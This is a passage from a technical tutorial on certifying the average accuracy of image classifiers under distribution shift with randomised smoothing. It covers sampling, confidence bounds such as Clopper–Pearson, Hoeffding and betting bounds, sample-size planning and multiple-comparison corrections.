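| 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.628 | 0.549 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.472 | 0.432 | 0.201 |

The best noise level σ in the table is 0.25 for a shift ε of 0.1, 0.5 for a shift of 0.2, and 1 for a shift of 0.8. A tester should therefore decide on ε before choosing σ.

Accuracy can level off as σ grows. Kumar and colleagues used a σ of 10 for colour shifts in one comparison, which reduces the penalty at ε = 0.2 to 0.008. At this σ, the largest of the three random colour numbers exceeds the second largest by more than 8 in about 44% of draws. One colour then becomes more than 256 times stronger relative to the next, leaving close to a single-channel picture. Very strong Gaussian noise thus approaches the random-channel noise. Once most tinted pictures show only one colour, more noise changes them little, so accuracy levels off while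 the penalty keeps falling.

The tester should choose σ using pictures that are not in the certification sample. Comparing several values of σ on the certification sample requires a correction, which a later section explains.

### Training with noise

The theorem allows any base model, but a network trained only on ordinary pictures may do badly on strongly tinted ones, which would lower the confidence bound and therefore the certified accuracy. Kumar and colleagues therefore apply random transformations during training. This often means training a new model, which *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes as a limitation of randomised smoothing. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a noise-removing network in front of a ready-made classifier. The two networks together count as the base model, so ψ stays the same.

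The smoothing noise determines ψ, so the deployed system must use exactly the noise for which the tester computed the penalty. The training noise is not in the formula and affects the certificate only through the model's accuracy, so the two levels can differ. In the comparison with σ = 10, Kumar and colleagues trained the network with a noise level of only 0.8. For brightness and saturation, they trained with a range of 8 and smoothed with a range of 12. A tester can try several training levels for each smoothing level and keep the model that scores best on the separate pictures.

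## Drawing and scoring the n samples

Once the noise and its penalty are settled, the tester needs to estimate the randomised model's expected accuracy on D. In their ICLR paper, Kumar and colleagues give pseudocode that does this with a single loop. The tester fixes the model, the noise, ε, α and the number of scores n, and then takes these steps:

1. Set a running total to 0.
2. Draw a labelled input (x, y) from D.
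3. Draw one perturbed copy x′ from the smoothing distribution at x.
4. Run the base model on x′ once and compute the score h(x′, y).
5. Add the score to the total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are n scores.
7. Compute the lower confidence bound from the total and n.
8. Subtract ψ(ε).

In the running example, one pass through the loop might draw a photograph of a truck and a reddish tint. If the base model predicts "truck", the total goes up by 1. The next pass might draw a photograph of a cat and a strong blue tint, and if the model predicts "dog", the total stays the same. After 100,000 passes, the total is 87,500. Step 7 has its own section below.

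### Why one noisy copy per image is enough

A single 0 or 1 is a very poor estimate of h̄ for the truck. But the tester doesn't need h̄ for any particular picture, only its average over D. Picture and tint together make one random draw, and the expected score of that draw is the quantity to be certified:

E[h(x′, y)] = E_D[h̄(x, y)] = p

Suppose the model recognises half the pictures in D under every tint and the other half under 75% of tints. A fresh picture with a fresh tint then scores 1 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, the same as if every picture had h̄ = 0.875. The total is therefore exactly binomial, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, however much h̄ varies between pictures. Scores that can fall between 0 and 1, such as the overlap of two outlines, also have the right mean, but their total isn't binomial and needs a different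 bound.

Certificates for individual predictions can't reduce sampling in this way, because each guarantee is about one fixed input. The standard estimator, as *Position* describes it, averages the model's output over many independent noisy copies of that input. Kumar and colleagues point out that certifying accuracy over the whole distribution takes roughly as many samples as certifying a single input by the older method.

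### The same noise in deployment

The pseudocode for prediction runs the randomised model, with a fresh draw from the tester's smoothing distribution for every input. This takes hardly more computation than running the base model alone.

Voting over several tints changes the model. Ten tinted copies of a picture reveal more about its original colours than one copy, so the noise hides a shift less well. The proof still works if we treat the ten copies as one large noisy input, but with Gaussian noise and m copies the penalty becomes ψ(√m × ε). In the running example, the penalty rises from 0.0995 to 0.31 with ten copies. The tester would also have to score the vote itself in step 4. The same applies to a system that tries several tints and keeps the most confident answer.

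### What the sample has to satisfy

The total is binomial with the right mean only if the draws are independent, come from D, and were not used to train or tune the model.

Scores from related pictures are not independent. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 video clips at random and scores 100 frames from each. If the model gets either every frame of a clip right or none of them, the 100,000 scores contain only 1,000 independent results. At an accuracy of 0.875 and α = 0.001, the sampling margin should then be about 3.2 percentage points instead of 0.3. *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, a University of Maryland thesis that includes the Wasserstein certificate, makes the general point that certificates built on independent inputs do not directly apply to streams of correlated items, and derives separate guarantees for models that process a stream through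 a sliding window of fixed size.

The noise must also be drawn independently for each picture, but a programming mistake can easily apply one random tint to a whole batch. Suppose there are 1,000 batches of 100 pictures, and the model's accuracy under a fixed tint has a standard deviation of 10 points from one tint to another. Sharing tints within batches then raises the standard error of the average score (the typical size of its random error) from 0.10 to 0.33 points. The tester can detect the mistake by counting the right answers in each batch, because the standard deviation of these totals would be about 10.5 with shared tints, compared with about 3.3 if the scores were independent. Totals for the video clips would also vary too widely.

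A tester can't tell from the scores alone that a sample came from the wrong source. Suppose the model is right on 95% of dogs and 80% of cats, and D is 90% cats and 10% dogs. The expected accuracy is 81.5%, but a sample with equal numbers of cats and dogs would give about 87.5%. No finite ε covers this difference, because the theorem doesn't allow the label shares to change. The tester has to compare the make-up of the sample with that of D, and account for any pictures that someone removed because they were blurred or hard to label.

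Pictures from the training set usually score too well because the network may have memorised them. A fall in accuracy on newly collected pictures from the same source is a sign of this, and a search for duplicates and near-duplicates can find the cause. Tuning on the test pictures usually inflates the score less. When a tester compares 20 equally good models on the same 10,000 pictures and keeps the best, its score will be too high by about 0.6 points on average if the models' errors are unrelated, and by less if they tend to fail on the same pictures. The results of Recht and colleagues are reassuring about this effect on benchmarks in general, but they can't support a claim of 99.9% confidence for one model.

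Kumar and colleagues faced a less obvious dependence in their experiments on poisoned training data. In the attack they started from, the attacker optimises the alterations to all the pictures jointly with a helper model, so each altered picture depends on the others, and a validation set split off afterwards would not be independent of the training set. They therefore trained the helper on 20,000 pictures, discarded those pictures, and kept the helper fixed while altering each remaining picture separately. They used 20,000 of these for training and 10,000 for validation.

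When they attacked the randomised model, they also used 100 noise draws to choose the size of the attack on each picture, then measured accuracy with 100 new ones. A tester who reruns the whole loop with several random seeds and keeps the highest total is choosing and measuring with the same draws, so the bound is too high more often than α allows.

Stopping early causes the same problem. If the tester recomputes the bound after every thousand scores and stops when it looks good, each check is another chance to overestimate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* avoids this for individual predictions by using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. The tester can then decide during sampling how many more draws to make, rather than fixing n in advance as an ordinary bound requires.

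### Scoring the same images more than once

Kumar and colleagues report computing their certificates from 100,000 samples, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Even with the training images included, CIFAR-10 has only 60,000, so its certificates must have used some images more than once.

The paper doesn't explain how the samples were drawn from a finite test set, and its pseudocode just samples from D. The sampling could have been ten passes through the test images with fresh noise each time, or random draws with replacement. The code linked from Kumar's list of publications may show how it was done.

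The choice matters because a second tint of the same picture is not a second independent draw from D. If the tester scores N independent images under m independent tints each, the variance of the average score is

Var(h̄)/N + E[h̄(1 − h̄)]/(Nm)

The first term comes from the random choice of images, and the second from the random choice of tints. Drawing more tints per image reduces only the second term. With m = 1, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/N, the usual binomial variance.

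The next table applies the formula to 10,000 images with ten tints each. All four rows have an expected accuracy of 0.875. The margins are for α = 0.001 and use the normal approximation. The last column gives the probability that a tester who treats the 100,000 scores as independent will compute a bound above the true accuracy.

| Smoothed scores | Standard error (points) | Margin needed (points) | Equivalent independent scores | Chance the usual bound is too high |
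| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.875 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Half at 1, half at 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 43,750 | 2% |
| 80% at 1, 10% at 0.75, 10% at 0 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 11,800 | 14% |
| 87.5% at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 16% |

In the last row, the model is either right on all ten tints of a picture or wrong on all ten, so the nine extra tints add no information. In this case, a bound that should be too high at most once in 1,000 times is too high about once in six. A network trained to ignore tints is probably closer to this row than to the first, since its answer rarely depends on the tint.

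The tester can tell whether h̄ varies between pictures from the spread of the scores. If every picture had h̄ = 0.875, the number of right answers out of ten would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 across pictures. In the last row, where every picture has either ten right answers or none, the standard deviation is 3.3.

The running example avoids the problem because it has 100,000 independent images. With only 10,000 images and smoothed scores like those in the last row, the lower confidence bound would be about 0.864 instead of 0.872, and the certified accuracy about 0.765 instead of 0.772. These changes are small compared with the ten-point penalty, but the effect on the stated confidence is much larger. Kumar and colleagues say that their lower bound holds for the whole distribution, not only the sampled images, but a binomial bound computed by counting reused images as new ones can't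 support that claim at 99.9% confidence.

It is also hard to say what the whole distribution D is for a benchmark. D is whatever source and selection process produced the original test set, so the tester can't go back to it for more pictures. Models were less accurate on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, which suggests that a certificate for the original population may not hold for new pictures, even if they are carefully collected to be of the same kind.

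### What to do with a small test set

The simplest solution is to score each image once, with one tint. With 10,000 test images, n is 10,000, the total is exactly binomial if the images are independent draws from D, and the margin at an accuracy of 0.875 is about 1.0 point. (If D is a finite archive and the tester never picks the same picture twice, the draws aren't quite independent. The total then varies slightly less than a binomial one, so the bound is still valid.)

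A tester who has already run ten tints per image can average the results into one score per image. This gives 10,000 independent scores between 0 and 1, and their mean is still an unbiased estimate of p. When h̄ is often strictly between 0 and 1, this estimate is also more precise than one from a single tint per image. In the second row of the table, its standard error is 0.16 points, compared with 0.33 for one tint per image. But the binomial bound no longer applies, and the simplest replacement, which uses only the range of the scores, has a margin of 1.9 points. Averaging therefore helps only with a bound that accounts for how much the scores vary. Even then, part of the margin comes from the choice of images, and only more images can reduce that part.

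The tester can also keep all 100,000 scores and make a narrower claim about average accuracy on these 10,000 images. D is then the test set, with each image equally likely. If the tester draws images at random with replacement and applies a fresh tint to each draw, the total score is exactly binomial, and the margin is about 0.3 points.

Ten passes through the test set also work for this claim, although the scores then have unequal probabilities of being 1. In *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956), Wassily Hoeffding proved that the chance of a total at least one above its expected value is never higher than it would be if every trial had the average probability. For example, one image that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong give a total of exactly 1, while two images with h̄ = 0.5 give a total of 2 a quarter of the time. A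 lower confidence bound is too high only when the total is well above its expected value, so the binomial bound remains valid and is, if anything, too cautious.

The penalty still applies to the narrower claim, but that claim covers only shifts of the test set. The certificate covers the same 10,000 pictures after recolouring by an average of up to 0.2. It doesn't cover new photographs, even from the same cameras on the same day. A photograph of a different truck is not a recolouring of any test picture, so its distance from all of them is infinite.

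## Turning the scores into a lower confidence bound

The sampling loop yields 87,500 correct answers out of 100,000. If the expected accuracy were 0.873, a total at least that high would occur about 3% of the time. If it were 0.870, that would happen about once in a million runs. The lower confidence bound is the expected accuracy at which the probability of a total at least that high equals α.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

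When every score is 0 or 1, the standard method is the one C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Kumar and colleagues use it in their experiments, usually with α = 0.001. Let X be the number of right answers in n independent tries by a model with expected accuracy p. After k right answers, the bound is

L(k) = the smallest p for which P(X ≥ k) is at least α

P(X ≥ k) increases with p, so a computer can find this p by trial and error. In the running example, it is 0.8717.

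To see why the bound is too high with probability at most α, suppose the true expected accuracy is p. L(k) exceeds p only if a model with accuracy p would get k or more right with probability below α. Let c be the smallest k for which this holds. The bound is then too high exactly when the model gets c or more right, which has probability below α by the definition of c.

There is also a direct formula. Imagine drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting those below p. The count has the same binomial distribution as X, and it is at least k exactly when the kth smallest number is below p. The kth smallest of n uniform numbers follows a standard distribution called Beta(k, n − k + 1). L(k) is therefore the α-quantile of that distribution, the value below which it has probability α. In Python, this takes one line:

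`scipy.stats.beta.ppf(alpha, k, n - k + 1)`

The formula needs k to be at least 1. If the model gets everything wrong, the bound is 0.

If the model gets everything right, P(X ≥ n) is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.9931, so a perfect score on 1,000 pictures is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula to show that the distance they can certify for an individual prediction has an upper limit. Even if the base classifier gives the same answer to every noisy copy, we can conclude from the sample only that it does so with probability at least α^(1/n).

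### Why the bound is cautious

The actual error probability of the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually below α, although the bound is often called exact. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* shows this with a sample of two and α = 0.05. The bound is 0 after no right answers, 0.025 after one and 0.224 after two. If the true accuracy is 0.1, the bound is too high only when both answers are right, which happens 1% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. If the true accuracy is 0.5, the bound is never too high.

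With n pictures, there are only n + 1 possible totals, and so only n + 1 possible bounds. The probability that the bound is too high can equal α only when the true accuracy is at one of those values. Between them it is smaller, and above the highest, α^(1/n), it is zero. With 100 pictures and α = 0.001, the highest possible bound is 0.933, so the bound can't be too high for a model that is right 95% of the time.

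A randomised version removes this slack. The tester draws one number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes the smallest p for which

P(X > k) + W × P(X = k) exceeds α

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and as W approaches 0 it approaches the ordinary bound for k + 1 right answers. In the two-picture example with a true accuracy of 0.5, both answers are right with probability 0.25. The randomised bound then exceeds 0.5 if W is below 0.2, so the error probability is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is exactly the permitted level. The error probability also equals 0.05 for every other true accuracy. The paper also proves, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma on the most powerful statistical tests, that no other valid bound is more likely to rule out an accuracy below the true one.

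This improvement matters most for certificates of individual predictions. With Gaussian noise, the distance these certificates cover grows without limit as the probability of the leading answer approaches 1, so a slightly higher bound near 1 can certify a much greater distance. The benefit is tiny for a certificate of average accuracy. In the running example, the actual error probability of the ordinary bound is already between 0.00097 and 0.001, and randomising raises the bound by at most about 0.00001.

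The randomised bound also has practical disadvantages that make the ordinary bound the better choice here. Two testers with identical scores can report different figures, and a tester who doesn't like the first W may be tempted to draw another, which would invalidate the guarantee. After a perfect score on 1,000 pictures, the bound is 0.9938 if W is 0.5, but 1 if W is 0.001 or less. One in a thousand testers with a perfect score would therefore have to report that the model never makes a mistake.

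### Why the normal approximation is unsafe

Many evaluation reports calculate error bars from a normal approximation. The one-sided version is

observed average − z × √(observed average × (1 − observed average) / n)

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, use it as a stand-in for the Clopper–Pearson bound, which has no simple algebraic formula. They assume at least 30 samples and a true probability that isn't too close to 0 or 1. When they averaged each bound over 100 trials, the averages were close together and converged quickly once n passed 100.

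That is good enough for their purpose of predicting how the certified distance changes with the number of samples. But two bounds can have similar averages and very different error rates. An error that should happen at most once in 1,000 trials will probably not appear in 100. The next table gives new calculations of how often the approximation is too high when α is 0.001.

| True expected accuracy | n | Chance the approximate bound is too high |
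| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.875 | 100,000 | 0.11% |
| 0.875 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.875 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% |

In the last two rows, the model has a 37% chance of a perfect score. After a perfect score, the estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives a bound of exactly 1. The fifth row shows that no fixed minimum for n makes the approximation safe, because the approximation needs more pictures as the accuracy gets closer to 1. The approximation would do little harm in the running example, but the exact bound takes only one line of code, so a certificate has no reason to use the approximation.

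### Scores between 0 and 1

When scores can fall between 0 and 1, as with the overlap measure for a segmentation model (one that outlines objects), their total is not binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply directly. Several other bounds can be used instead, and all of them require independent scores between 0 and 1.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest one:

L = average score − √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

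The margin depends only on n and α. In the running example it is 0.0059, and it would be the same if every picture scored exactly 0.875, because the formula has to allow for the most variable scores possible, an even mix of 0s and 1s.

The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound also takes the average into account. An average of 0.875 is incompatible with an even mix of 0s and 1s, so it limits how much the scores can vary. For an average score a, the bound is the value p below a that satisfies

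a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) = ln(1/α) / n

The left side is the relative entropy, which measures how poorly a coin with probability p fits results with average a. It is always at least 2(a − p)², and replacing it with this expression gives Hoeffding's bound. The relative-entropy bound is therefore never lower than Hoeffding's.

For scores of 0 and 1, this bound is never higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound, because it replaces the exact binomial probability with an upper limit. In the running example it is 0.8711. At that accuracy, the exact probability of 87,500 or more right answers is about 0.0001, a tenth of the upper limit. When every answer is right, both bounds equal α^(1/n).

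### Using the spread of the scores

A segmentation model might have overlap scores between 0.7 and 1 on almost every picture. These scores vary much less than a mix of 0s and 1s with the same average, but neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the relative-entropy bound gets tighter as a result.

Bernstein's inequality takes variance into account, but the tester needs to know an upper limit on that variance. Cohen and colleagues had such a limit when they converted certificates for individual test images into a lower bound for the whole test set. Each certificate had a probability of at most α of being false, so the variance of that outcome was at most α(1 − α). With α = 0.001, 10,000 images and a further 0.001 chance of failure, their formula subtracts at most about a quarter of a percentage point from the measured accuracy. Hoeffding's margin alone would be 1.9 points.

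A tester usually doesn't know the variance in advance and has to estimate it. The empirical Bernstein bound of Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil allows for the error in that estimate:

L = average score − √(2V ln(2/α) / n) − 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

Here V is the sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator. The bound is already one-sided, and the 2 in ln(2/α) is there because the average and the variance estimate could each be too far from the true value, so each gets half of α. The last term doesn't depend on the variance. It is negligible for 100,000 scores but lowers the bound by 1.8 points for 1,000.

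Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed bounds based on betting, which usually have smaller margins. To test whether the expected score could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will be higher than m. Each score s multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(s − m)

where the stake λ is between 0 and 1/m, so the money can never become negative. The gambler must choose each stake before seeing the score it applies to. If the expected score really is m, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so the chance of ending with 1/α units or more is at most α. The tester therefore rules out every m for which the gambler ends with at least 1/α units, and the bound is the smallest m that remains.

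Suppose 500 pictures have an overlap of 0.775 and another 500 have an overlap of 0.975, and the gambler uses a stake of 1 throughout. For m = 0.85, each low score multiplies the money by 0.925 and each high score multiplies it by 1.125, so each pair of one low and one high score increases it by about 4%. After 500 such pairs, the gambler has about 440 million units, far more than the 1,000 needed to rule out 0.85. For m = 0.87, the gambler ends with about 1.01 units, so 0.87 remains possible. The money reaches 1,000 units at m = 0.8631, which is the bound.

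A larger stake gains more from high scores but loses more on low ones. A stake of 1/m would lose everything on a single score of 0. A tester can choose a fixed stake using separate pictures, or adjust it during the test using only the scores so far, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas do.

### Rounding the scores at random

The tester can also turn the scores back into 0s and 1s by rounding each score s to 1 with probability s and to 0 otherwise. For example, an overlap of 0.775 has a 77.5% chance of becoming 1. The expected score doesn't change, and the total is binomial again, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies exactly.

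The disadvantage of rounding is that it adds randomness, which moves the average of the 1,000 overlaps above by about one percentage point in either direction. Rounding also discards the information that the original scores were close together. The tester must round only once and keep the result.

Rounding every score above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0 is valid, since each result is a score of 0 or 1, but the certificate then covers the share of pictures with an overlap above 0.5 instead of the average overlap. In the example, this share is 100% in the sample even though the average overlap is 0.875.

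### Comparing the bounds

The next table compares the bounds for three sets of scores, each with an average of 0.875. The first is the running example. In the other two, half the pictures have an overlap of 0.775 and half have 0.975, so the standard deviation is 0.1. All the figures are new calculations with α = 0.001.

| Bound | Running example, n = 100,000 | Overlaps, n = 100,000 | Overlaps, n = 1,000 |
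| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.8717 | 0.8717 after typical rounding | 0.8396 after typical rounding |
| Betting, fixed stake | 0.8711 | 0.8738 | 0.8631 |
| Relative entropy | 0.8711 | 0.8711 | 0.8327 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.8707 | 0.8736 | 0.8449 |
| Hoeffding | 0.8691 | 0.8691 | 0.8162 |

The betting row uses stakes of 0.035, 0.12 and 1, each chosen to suit the scores in its column. A tester who had to estimate a good stake would usually get a slightly lower bound. With scores of 0 and 1, the best fixed stake gives exactly the relative-entropy bound, so the two bounds agree in the first column.

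Clopper–Pearson gives the highest bound in the running example, but betting and empirical Bernstein give higher bounds when the scores are close together. For an average score of 0.875, empirical Bernstein gives a higher bound than typical random rounding if the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.25 with 100,000 pictures, or below about 0.14 with 1,000. If a segmentation model sometimes misses the object completely, the standard deviation of its scores could easily be above 0.14.

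With 100,000 pictures, the choice of bound makes little difference to the certificate. In the running example, the best and worst bounds give certified accuracies of 0.772 and 0.770. With 1,000 overlaps, they differ by 4.7 percentage points, almost half the ten-point penalty.

These bounds also help a tester who has averaged the results of ten tints for each of 10,000 pictures. In the earlier example with smoothed scores of 1 and 0.75, empirical Bernstein reduces the margin from Hoeffding's 1.9 points to about 0.8, and betting with a suitable stake reduces it to about 0.6. Both margins are smaller than the 1.0-point margin for a single tint per picture.

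The tester should choose the method before looking at the certification scores. Each bound is too high with probability at most α, but the highest of five could be too high with probability up to 5α. To help choose, the tester can use pictures set aside for tuning to see how much the scores vary. The method also determines what to save during sampling. The total and n are enough for Hoeffding and relative entropy, but empirical Bernstein also needs the sum of the squared scores, and betting and random rounding need each score.

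### Mistakes with standard software

Many statistical routines return a two-sided interval, which splits α equally between a lower and an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues give this line for a one-sided bound:

`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

The routine halves the doubled value, so all of α goes to the lower limit. Without the doubling, the running example would give 0.8715 instead of 0.8717, which is valid but slightly too cautious. Omitting `alpha` is more serious because the default of 0.05 would give a lower limit of 0.8729, with a 2.5% chance of error instead of 0.1%. If `method` is omitted, the routine uses the normal approximation.

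*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* uses "upper interval" for the range from the lower bound up to 1, so a tester who wants a lower bound needs the left end of that interval.

A binomial routine may also accept a fractional total without warning. The Beta formula returns a plausible number for k = 87,500.4, but the proof above covers only whole numbers of right answers. Rounding the total first can make the bound wrong more often than α allows. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on 27% of pictures and 0 on the rest, so its expected score is 0.216. In a sample of two pictures, there is a 7.3% chance that it scores 0.8 on both. The total is then 1.6, which rounds to 2 and gives a bound of 0.224 at α = 0.05. The bound is too high in 7.3% of samples, which is more than the 5% allowed.

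## Choosing the sample size and the confidence level

The tester should choose the number of scores n and the allowed error probability α before drawing the certification sample. Both affect only the sampling margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many scores.

### Planning the sample size

A simple formula gives the approximate number of draws for a chosen margin:

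n ≈ z² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here z is the normal quantile for 1 − α (3.09 for α = 0.001), and p is a guess at the expected accuracy, usually from the tuning pictures. With p = 0.875 and α = 0.001, a margin of one percentage point needs about 10,400 draws, and a tenth of a point needs about 1.04 million. A tester with no idea of the accuracy can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest n, about 23,900 for a one-point margin.

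The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is safe to use for planning even though it is unsafe as a bound. If n turns out to be too small, an exact bound is still valid, but the margin is wider than the tester wanted. A one-point margin in the running example takes about 11,000 draws, slightly more than the formula gives, because the bound has to rule out accuracies below 0.875, where the scores vary more than they do at 0.875.

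Half of all samples also have a below-average score, so a tester who must reach a set level should allow for bad luck. If p₀ is the level that the lower confidence bound has to reach, the number of draws is about

n ≈ (z√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z′√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − p₀)²

where z′ is the normal quantile for the desired chance of success, 0 for an even chance and 1.645 for 95%. Suppose a customer requires a certified accuracy of 0.77 at ε = 0.2. The lower confidence bound must then be at least 0.8695. If the true expected accuracy is 0.875, about 35,000 draws give an even chance of reaching this level, and about 82,000 give a 95% chance. The 100,000 draws of the running example give about 98%.

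Far fewer samples are enough when the true accuracy is well away from the required level. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the usual choice of α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 leaves unstated the chance of missing a true claim, which is often absurdly small. If the true probability is 0.5 and we test whether it is above or below 0.4, the chance of wrongly answering "below" is only about 2 in a billion with 1,000 samples.

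### The cost of confidence

The next table gives exact Clopper–Pearson results for an observed score of 87.5%. The margins are in percentage points, and the certified accuracy is for ε = 0.2.

| n | Margin, α = 0.05 | Margin, α = 0.001 | Margin, α = one in a million | Lower bound, α = 0.001 | Certified accuracy, α = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.840 | 0.740 |
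| 10,000 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 0.864 | 0.765 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.874 | 0.774 |

With a large sample, raising the confidence level widens the margin only slightly. With 100,000 pictures, going from α = 0.05 to one in a million makes the error 50,000 times less likely and widens the margin by a third of a point, because the margin grows roughly with the square root of ln(1/α). With 1,000 pictures, the same change widens the margin by 3.7 points, so a tester with a small sample has reason to accept a larger α.

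The right α depends partly on how many certificates people will rely on. An organisation that issues 1,000 certificates a year could issue up to 50 false ones on average with α = 0.05, but at most one on average with α = 0.001. An α much below 0.001 has little practical value, because α covers only bad luck in the sampling. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the tester drew the pictures from the wrong source or made a programming mistake, an α of one in a million still leaves a total risk of about one in a thousand.

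### When more data stop helping

Increasing the sample size does not reduce the penalty, which is 9.95 percentage points in the running example. Even a tester who knew that the expected accuracy on D was exactly 0.875 could certify only 0.7755. A sample of 100,000 pictures already certifies 0.772.

A reasonable rule is to stop at the n for which the sampling margin is a tenth of the penalty. Any further sampling could then typically raise the certified accuracy by at most another tenth of the penalty. Putting this margin into the planning formula gives

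n ≈ 100 × z² × p(1 − p) / ψ(ε)²

For the running example, the rule gives a sample of about 10,600 pictures, and the certified accuracy would be about 0.765. A smaller shift needs a larger sample because its penalty is smaller. With the same noise, the rule gives about 42,000 pictures for ε = 0.1 and about 2,700 for ε = 0.4. The tester can calculate the sample size in advance, since ψ(ε) doesn't depend on the scores. If the noise has no penalty, as with random hue rotations, the rule gives no finite sample size, and the tester has to decide directly how small a margin justifies a larger sample.

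Labelling pictures usually takes longer than the computation. Kumar and colleagues report that a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, so a million would take about four minutes. But if a person needs ten seconds to label a picture, 10,000 labels take about 28 hours and 100,000 take about 278. Beyond about 10,000 pictures, the tester in the running example would probably gain more from improving the model than from labelling more pictures, because each extra point of accuracy under the noise adds a point to the certificate.

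### What one sample supports

For a fixed model and a fixed noise level, one lower confidence bound gives a valid certificate for every ε at once, because only one random event can make any of them false: the bound exceeding the true expected accuracy on D. The running example's bound of 0.872 therefore gives a whole curve:

| Shift size ε | Penalty | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.822 |
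| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.772 |
| 0.4 | 0.197 | 0.674 |
| 0.8 | 0.383 | 0.489 |
| 1.6 | 0.683 | 0.189 |

The curve reaches zero at an ε of about 2.4. The tester can read off any point on it, even after seeing the scores, without dividing α. Nor does the tester need to divide α to use the smaller penalties for more limited shifts, such as a shift that moves no picture by more than a fixed distance, because they apply to the same lower confidence bound.

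*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses the same reasoning to certify how likely a controlled system is to behave acceptably when its inputs change. The size of change it allows depends on a single lower bound and holds with the same confidence as that bound. But the definition of acceptable behaviour must be fixed independently of the sample, or the bound must hold for all candidate definitions simultaneously.

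The same condition applies to accuracy on parts of the data. If the tester also wants a lower bound for each of ten classes, using the same 100,000 pictures, these make eleven bounds together with the overall one. Any of them could be too high, so the tester should give each α/11. The penalty also changes, because a shift that moves the pictures by 0.2 on average might move only the trucks. If a tenth of the pictures are trucks, they could move by 2 on average, and the penalty for that class would be ψ(2), or 0.79.

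### Choosing among models and noise levels

Testers often want to try several models or noise levels and certify the best. If they choose it using the certification sample, it may win partly by luck, and its lower confidence bound then exceeds the true value more often than α allows. With 25 equally good models whose errors are independent, the highest of the 25 bounds is too high about 2.5% of the time for α = 0.001 and about 72% of the time for α = 0.05. The problem is much smaller when one model is clearly better than the others, since it would win on almost any sample, but the tester doesn't know beforehand whether this is the case.

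One solution is to make the choice on a separate sample and use the certification sample only for the winner, with the full α. Methods for certifying individual predictions routinely do this. For example, *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects the digital fingerprints used to recognise copies of pictures, draws one set of noisy copies to find the most frequent answer and an independent set to bound its probability. The algorithm printed by Seferis and colleagues uses the same noisy copies for both steps, so its error probability could be about twice α when two answers are equally likely.

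Those methods need only fresh noise because the input is fixed, but a certificate of average accuracy also needs fresh pictures. If the tester chose a noise level because it did well on one set of pictures, the same luck would still inflate the accuracy measured on new tints of those pictures.

The other solution is to divide α by the number of combinations tested. For 25 combinations, such as five training levels and five smoothing levels, the tester computes each bound with α = 0.001/25 = 0.00004. The chance that any of the 25 bounds is too high is then at most 0.001, even if the scores are related, so the tester can pick the best one. With 100,000 pictures, the margin grows from 0.33 to 0.42 points. Even 1,000 combinations would raise it only to 0.50 points.

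The shares of α can be unequal. A tester with a strong favourite could give it half of α and divide the rest equally among the other 24. The margin would then be 0.35 points for the favourite and 0.43 for each of the others. The tester must fix the shares before seeing the scores.

The two solutions give similar margins. If the tester has 100,000 pictures and uses 10,000 of them to select a model, the margin on the remaining 90,000 is 0.34 points. This is slightly smaller than the margin from dividing α, but the selection uses fewer pictures, so the tester is more likely to pick a model that isn't quite the best. A poor choice lowers the certified accuracy but doesn't make it invalid. If the tester already has separate tuning pictures, it is clearly better to select the model on those.

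Kumar and colleagues tried several levels of training noise and report the highest certified accuracies, 87.9% for hue shifts and 87.1% for the random-channel noise. They don't mention dividing α among these levels. With 100,000 independent samples, a correction for 25 levels would lower these figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the reuse of test images is a greater concern.

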